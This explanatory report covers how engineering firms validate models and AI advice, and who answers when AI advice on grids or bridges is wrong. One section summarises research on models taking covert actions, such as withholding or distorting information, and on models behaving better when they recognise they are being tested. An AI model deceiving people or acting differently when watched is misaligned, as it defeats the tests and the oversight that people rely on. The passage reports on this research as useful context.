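PG&E's model for its local distribution lines divides the surrounding land into squares 100 metres across. For each square, it multiplies the estimated chance that a line will start a fire by the harm such a fire would do, based on simulations of how it would spread. PG&E's equipment starts hundreds of fires a year, so analysts can test the estimated chances against years of data that weren't used to build the model. They can't test the harm estimates in the same way because very few of those fires become disasters. If the simulations overstate the harm in one type of terrain, the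 company could spend heavily in the wrong places for years before anyone noticed.

PG&E hired the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics to review the 2021 version of the model. The consultants broadly supported using it to rank locations for work and recommended improvements. Although PG&E paid for the review, it was a more useful check than the company's own assurances. State officials also review each utility's wildfire plan.

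A favorable review of a model doesn't show that a utility follows it. In April 2021, the regulator placed PG&E under stricter oversight because less than 5 percent of its enhanced tree work in 2020 was on the 20 lines its own rankings put at highest risk. Those rankings came before the 2021 model, but a better model would not have corrected the problem.

The model also covers only distribution lines, which are just one source of fire risk. The 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, started when a worn hook failed on a high-voltage transmission line. Even excellent results for distribution lines would not show whether the model could predict that kind of failure.

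### Testing language models

A language model is harder to validate than a pipe model because it can give different answers to the same question. An engineering firm should therefore ask each test question several times, but it still needs a wide range of questions. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested a control-room assistant on 118 tasks in 590 runs, and it succeeded in 93.7 percent of the runs. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all the runs were independent, but about 4.4 points if repeated runs of a task always gave the same result, because there would then be only 118 independent cases.

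The supplier may also replace the model. A firm can keep a set of its own past jobs with known answers, never give it to the supplier, and test every new version on it. To detect changes made without notice, the firm can run a few of these jobs each week.

Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

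However, after the training, the models' written reasoning more often mentioned being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased these mentions and more common when they reduced them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests more often, and covert actions could be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

Other developers have found the same problem. Anthropic reported later that month that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model expressed suspicion of being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in one automated set of tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased somewhat. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Newer models may do this more or less often, and a model can recognise a test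 without mentioning it in its reasoning.

These experiments looked for deception and other misconduct rather than engineering mistakes, so they don't show that engineering test scores are too high, but they give firms a reason to avoid tests that look artificial. Shadow use helps because the model receives real jobs in the usual format, with nothing to mark them as tests. A pipe model built from decision trees doesn't need this precaution because it only converts facts about a pipe into a probability.

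### Checking each answer with a solver

An owner can test an advice system beforehand and, for some advice, also check each answer. If a language model proposes a way to relieve an overloaded power line, an engineer can use a trusted solver to calculate the resulting flows. A satisfactory result shows that the proposal keeps the lines within their limits for the network, demand and failures entered into the solver. The engineer doesn't have to trust the language model's arithmetic or explanation.

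A solver's result can't show whether the right problem was entered. Suppose an operator asks whether a line can be taken out of service at tomorrow's evening peak, and the model runs the solver for noon. The solver reports that the neighbouring line would reach 82 percent of its capacity, which is correct for noon, but at the peak it would reach 108 percent. Rerunning the solver on the same input would give 82 percent again, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

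Mylonas and colleagues' assistant works with a computer model of the Greek transmission network. Its language model may only choose approved tools and fill in their settings. Separate software runs the tools and inserts every number in the answer from their results. When the researchers removed this software, only 39.2 percent of answers had numbers supported by the tools' results. With the software in place, about 37 of the 590 runs still failed at their task. The researchers also point out that a calculation can give the same output every time even if its inputs are uncertain.

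Engineers can check which problem the solver was given by having the software display the date, hour, equipment and limits directly from the solver's input. This is safer than relying on the language model's summary, which might repeat what the operator asked for instead of what the model entered. A second engineer can also write down the problem separately and compare the two versions. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe a tool at the French grid operator RTE that can export an analysis as a program, which an engineer could read and rerun. They plan to test the solver tools on their own, then the AI agents that use them, and then how both work for staff, but so far they report only preliminary tests.

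Before relying on a calculation for tomorrow, an operator can look for errors in the solver's description of the network by running the solver for the present hour and comparing the calculated flows with meter readings. If the calculated flow on a line is 300 megawatts and the metered flow is 360, the network description, the demand figures or the meter is wrong. A close match is evidence that the solver represents current conditions accurately, but it doesn't test tomorrow's forecast or show how the grid would behave after a failure.

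## Who answers when the advice is wrong

Even a well-tested AI system will sometimes be wrong, and a reviewer will sometimes miss the mistake. If the mistake hurts someone, people will want to know who must explain the decision, who pays and who deserves punishment, and these may be different people.

Suppose a US state hires an engineering firm to inspect a steel bridge that the state owns. A drone photographs a corroded girder, an AI tool rates the girder as sound, and an engineer at the firm accepts the rating. The state postpones a planned repair for two years, and the girder fails under a truck.

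### What each party could have to answer for

| | Possible failing | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Claiming more accuracy than its tests supported, or not warning that the tool misses corrosion under paint | Test results for each type of bridge, versions released, warnings to customers |
| **Engineer** | Accepting the rating without a check that a competent engineer would have made | The photographs she saw, the tool's rating, her own rating and reasons |
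| **Firm** | Choosing an untested tool, or giving the engineer too little time | Trial results, reasons for choosing the tool, workloads, training |
| **Owner** | Postponing the repair on weak evidence, or ignoring earlier warnings | Past inspection reports, the decision to postpone and who made it |

Failings like these can combine without any AI. Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed in January 2022 after corrosion weakened one of its steel legs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the city for not acting on maintenance recommendations that inspectors had repeated for years. It also criticised the quality of the inspections, the calculations of how much weight the bridge could carry, and the state's oversight.

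An AI tool adds another party and makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. If the owner's database holds only the final rating, nobody can tell later whether the engineer agreed with the tool or never looked at the girder. Most people the ACEC Research Institute interviewed wanted a record of how AI contributed to the work, how engineers reviewed its output, which assumptions they accepted or rejected, and how they reached the decision. They did not want firms to document every use of AI. For the girder, the firm would also need to keep the original photographs and the tool's version number, since the supplier may have replaced the tool by the time of the failure.

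A claimant in a negligence case must generally show that the mistake caused the loss, meaning that a proper check would more likely than not have prevented it. In the 2019 study of steel specimens, inspectors found 65 percent of the cracks, so a court might conclude that a careful inspector would have found a similar one. But inspectors in the earlier federal study found only about 4 percent of small weld cracks. An engineer who carelessly accepted a wrong rating for such a weld might escape liability because a careful check would probably have missed the crack too. Engineers therefore have the least liability-related reason to check where defects are hardest to see.

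### The United States regulates the inspection

The US federal National Bridge Inspection Standards apply to people and organisations. A qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. The report must name the responsible team leader, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Samsami searched the full text of the Standards and found no mention of artificial intelligence, automation or drones. An AI tool may help the team, but a rating based only on photographs can't replace the inspection.

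The state has duties too. It may delegate inspections, but Lubkin and Drda explain in *National Bridge Inspection Standards* that an organisation that delegates remains accountable for every part of its programme. The state in the example could not satisfy its federal regulator by blaming the firm or the tool.

Who compensates an injured driver depends mostly on each state's negligence law, not on these rules. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the average loss it would have prevented.

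Suppose a girder rated as sound has a 0.05 percent chance of failing before the next inspection, and a failure would cost $50 million. A hands-on check costs $5,000 and would prevent half of such failures. On average, the check prevents a loss of $12,500 (0.5 × 0.0005 × 50 million), which is more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent by Hand's test. If the chance of failure were 0.01 percent, the check would prevent a loss of only $2,500, and skipping it would be reasonable. Courts use the test as a guide and seldom do the arithmetic. Engineers could rarely do it either, because they don't know how often their tools miss serious corrosion.

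A claim against the developer would be harder. Software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes its customer, and US courts have not settled when software counts as a product under the law on defective products.

### The European Union regulates some of the software

The EU's AI Act applies to software directly, but its strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. The high-risk uses listed in *Annex III* include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not mention bridges or other structures. Samsami concludes that a tool that rates a bridge's condition is not high-risk, but one that assigns work to bridge crew members based on their individual behaviour is.

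Samsami is right about the wording, but a bridge tool can still qualify as high-risk through the entry for road traffic. The draft examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include one that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, because it helps prevent a collapse. The Commission does not consider predictive maintenance high-risk when it is only one of several safety measures.

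The girder tool falls between these examples. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that detecting a maintenance need can be a safety function if neglecting that need could directly compromise the infrastructure. The organisation using the tool must also be one its government has designated a critical entity. A tool that supplements hands-on inspections is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that replaces them at a designated road operator might be. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, having an engineer approve each rating would not change the classification.

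The developer has some influence over how its tool is classified. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its developer intends. Tools meant only to assist users or improve efficiency do not have one. A developer could therefore market a corrosion detector as a way to save inspection time, even if owners come to depend on it for safety. The detector might still be classed as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can also qualify because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the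 Act authoritatively.

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many bridge owners are public authorities, so they could have nearly four more years to make systems already in use comply. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

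Even if the system is classified as high-risk, the evidence needed after a collapse might not be kept. The Act requires organisations to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but the girder fails up to two years after the rating.

Compensation depends on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A driver hurt in the collapse might be able to claim against the tool's developer, though the developer might argue that a rating is merely information, which the directive does not treat as a product. A public owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of its bridge.

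### Negligence and professional rules in England

In England, a client who loses money through bad engineering advice can usually claim against the engineer's firm for negligence or breach of contract. HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence* (2026) explains that this remains true when the error came from AI, although the professional may have a claim against the AI provider.

English courts judge professionals by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 medical case. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of people in the same profession would accept what he or she did. This could protect an engineer who checked the girder's rating as thoroughly as most competent firms do. As with NSPE's ethics rulings, the standard could fall over time if quick checks became normal. But since *Bolitho*, a 1997 case, courts can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. An engineer who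 approved 300 ratings in an afternoon would be hard to defend, even if many others did the same.

Accepted practice can also count against people who avoid AI. HCR Law suggests that refusing to use a widely used tool that is demonstrably safer may one day be negligent, but it cites no case in which a court has decided this.

An injured driver could claim against the highway authority. Under the Highways Act 1980, the authority has a defence if it took reasonable care to keep the road safe, but hiring a competent contractor is not enough. It must also show that it gave the contractor proper instructions and that the contractor followed them. An authority that specified which AI ratings an engineer must check on site would have a stronger defence than one that let its contractor decide.

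Surveyors have more detailed rules on AI than engineers do. A standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has been mandatory for its members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026. According to Stockdale, Miah and McCaffrey (2026), who work for the consultancy McBains, firms must keep a register of the AI systems they use and a register of risks that covers bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what is known about a system's training data, and what happens to data that users enter. Surveyors need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI system, and they must tell clients when and how they use AI.

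The standard makes it easier to find out what went wrong because a client can ask to see the registers, but Stockdale and colleagues note that firms have no formal way to confirm that they comply. The standard also wouldn't bind the engineer in the girder example unless she or her firm belonged to RICS. McArdle and Benz (2025), in *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers*, found no equivalent standard from the Institution of Civil Engineers or the Institution of Structural Engineers.

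Few firms seem worried about their legal position. Samsami reports that only 11 percent of respondents in RICS's 2025 survey named legal and regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to using AI, the lowest figure for any barrier. In Samsami's view, this is because the sector has not examined the question, not because the law is clear.

### What insurers have excluded

Engineering firms usually rely on insurance to pay large claims, so an exclusion for AI could leave a victim with a valid claim against a firm that can't pay it.

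Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Verisk's definition covers systems that learn from data and can create content such as text or images. An inspection report drafted by a language model would fall under this definition, but a neural network that only rates photographs might not.

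These forms may matter less to engineers than they appear to, because engineering firms' general liability policies commonly exclude professional mistakes, which separate professional liability policies cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A firm whose policy contains this exclusion might have no cover for the girder failure, even if the engineer's carelessness contributed to it.

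The existence of these exclusions doesn't show how many engineers' policies include them. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to reassess their cover as they use more AI, and an owner could check a firm's policy before hiring the firm. Insurers can also keep covering AI but ask firms how they control it. McArdle and Benz suggest that professions without detailed rules may need closer scrutiny.

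### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that its maker did not write and its user cannot inspect. Matthias concluded that neither could fairly be blamed for everything it did, so society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

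The girder tool fits this argument only partly, because a fixed version does not learn in use. Still, its developer could not have predicted that it would pass this particular girder. Critics of the argument reply that blame doesn't require such a precise prediction. The developer and the firm could foresee that the tool would pass some badly corroded girders. People chose the tool, approved it for this bridge, and either monitored its results or failed to. They can answer for how well they did this work. In 2015 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that whether a gap appears depends on how people decide to assign responsibility as well as on the technology.

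Responsibility is easier to assign before a failure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to say who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code concerns systemic risks from powerful models, but a bridge owner could divide responsibility for a rating tool in a similar way.

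Sometimes nobody will deserve blame. If the developer tested the tool well, the engineer checked the girder carefully and the owner had good reason to wait, the failure may be bad luck, as it would be if the steel had a hidden flaw. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several kinds of responsibility gap, and distinguished having nobody to blame from having nobody who can explain what happened. Even when nobody was at fault, an owner can still explain its decision and compensate the victims.

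Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Samsami cites Ben Green, who similarly found that human oversight often makes people responsible for decisions without giving them the information, time or standing to decide properly.

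Suppose the firm gives its engineer 400 ratings to approve in a 40-hour week. She has six minutes for each, while a hands-on check takes two hours, so the firm has in effect decided that she will accept nearly all of them. The firm should answer for that decision. Her licence gives her more power than most operators have, since she can refuse to sign, and her professional duties may require her to. But that power protects her less if she would lose her job for refusing.

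### What accountability adds to reliability

A reliable tool reduces the number of failures. Accountability affects how hard people try to prevent the rest, whether victims receive compensation, and whether anyone learns from what happened.

A test on badly corroded girders might cost the developer $100,000 and prevent losses averaging $500,000. The test is worthwhile overall, but if the developer's contracts leave it with only a tenth of any loss, the test saves it just $50,000, and it has no financial reason to run the test. A party that bears a share *s* of the losses gains from paying for a precaution only if *s* times the loss prevented exceeds the cost. If four parties always split losses equally, none of them would gain from paying for a precaution unless it prevented losses of more than four times its cost. Negligence law partly avoids this problem, because a party that took reasonable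 care owes nothing, while one that did not may owe a large share.

The people most at fault cannot always pay. When the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, 13 people died. The NTSB traced the collapse to undersized steel connecting plates, a design mistake from the 1960s. State law limited Minnesota's liability to $1 million for the whole accident, so the legislature created a compensation fund that paid victims about $37 million. URS, a consultancy that had evaluated the bridge, later settled victims' claims for about $52 million without admitting fault.

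After that collapse, the Federal Highway Administration asked bridge owners to check the strength of similar plates. If the only response to the girder's failure were to revoke the engineer's licence, the same tool could go on approving corroded girders elsewhere. Investigators need to be able to find the cause without first deciding who should pay. US law helps by barring NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

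### Comparing possible arrangements

| | Incentive to prevent mistakes | Compensation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The engineer and firm answer alone** | Strong for them, weak for the developer | Limited by the firm's insurance | Little if the parties settle privately |
| **The owner pays first, then claims from others** | Strong for the owner | Dependable, unless the law caps it | Depends on what the owner publishes |
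| **The developer gives a warranty** | Strong for the developer, within the warranty's terms | An agreed sum for the customer | Good, because someone must measure the error rate |
| **People report incidents confidentially** | Weak on its own | None | Good, including from mistakes that did no harm |

A warranty would be most useful if it covered an error rate that the owner can measure before anything collapses. Suppose the developer promises that no more than 1 percent of girders rated as sound are badly corroded. The owner does hands-on inspections of 400 girders chosen at random from those rated as sound, and the developer pays if nine or more are badly corroded. If the mistakes are independent, the developer has about a 2 percent chance of having to pay when the true rate is 1 percent, and about an 85 percent chance when it is 3 percent.

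Developers will want to restrict such warranties to clear photographs and common types of bridge. Owners could learn from those restrictions where not to rely on the tool. Buyers also have reason to doubt a developer that advertises 99 percent accuracy but won't guarantee anything close to it.

Incident reporting would reveal mistakes that are too rare for one owner to notice. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake once every ten years for each owner, 100 owners will see about ten a year between them. Existing schemes would catch only some of these. FHWA (2026) lists procedures for reporting and monitoring critical findings among the bridge-inspection requirements, but the rules don't require reports to say whether software had missed the problem. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this wouldn't cover a wrong rating that an engineer caught in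 time. CROSS, the confidential scheme for structural safety, could collect such cases if engineers recorded the tool and version they used.

Fear of liability discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. US aviation reduces this problem with a confidential reporting scheme that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar scheme for AI advice could protect an engineer who reports that she accepted a wrong rating from an AI, while leaving injured people free to sue.

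Samsami reports that the European Construction Industry Federation opposes new layers of liability where existing law is enforced, AI use is documented, and human experts can trace and audit it. This is reasonable where records are good and a firm has enough insurance. But an injured driver can't inspect a tool, choose an engineer or negotiate a software contract. It is fairer for the owner to compensate the driver first and then recover what it can from the firm and the developer, because the owner chose whom to hire and decided to postpone the repair.
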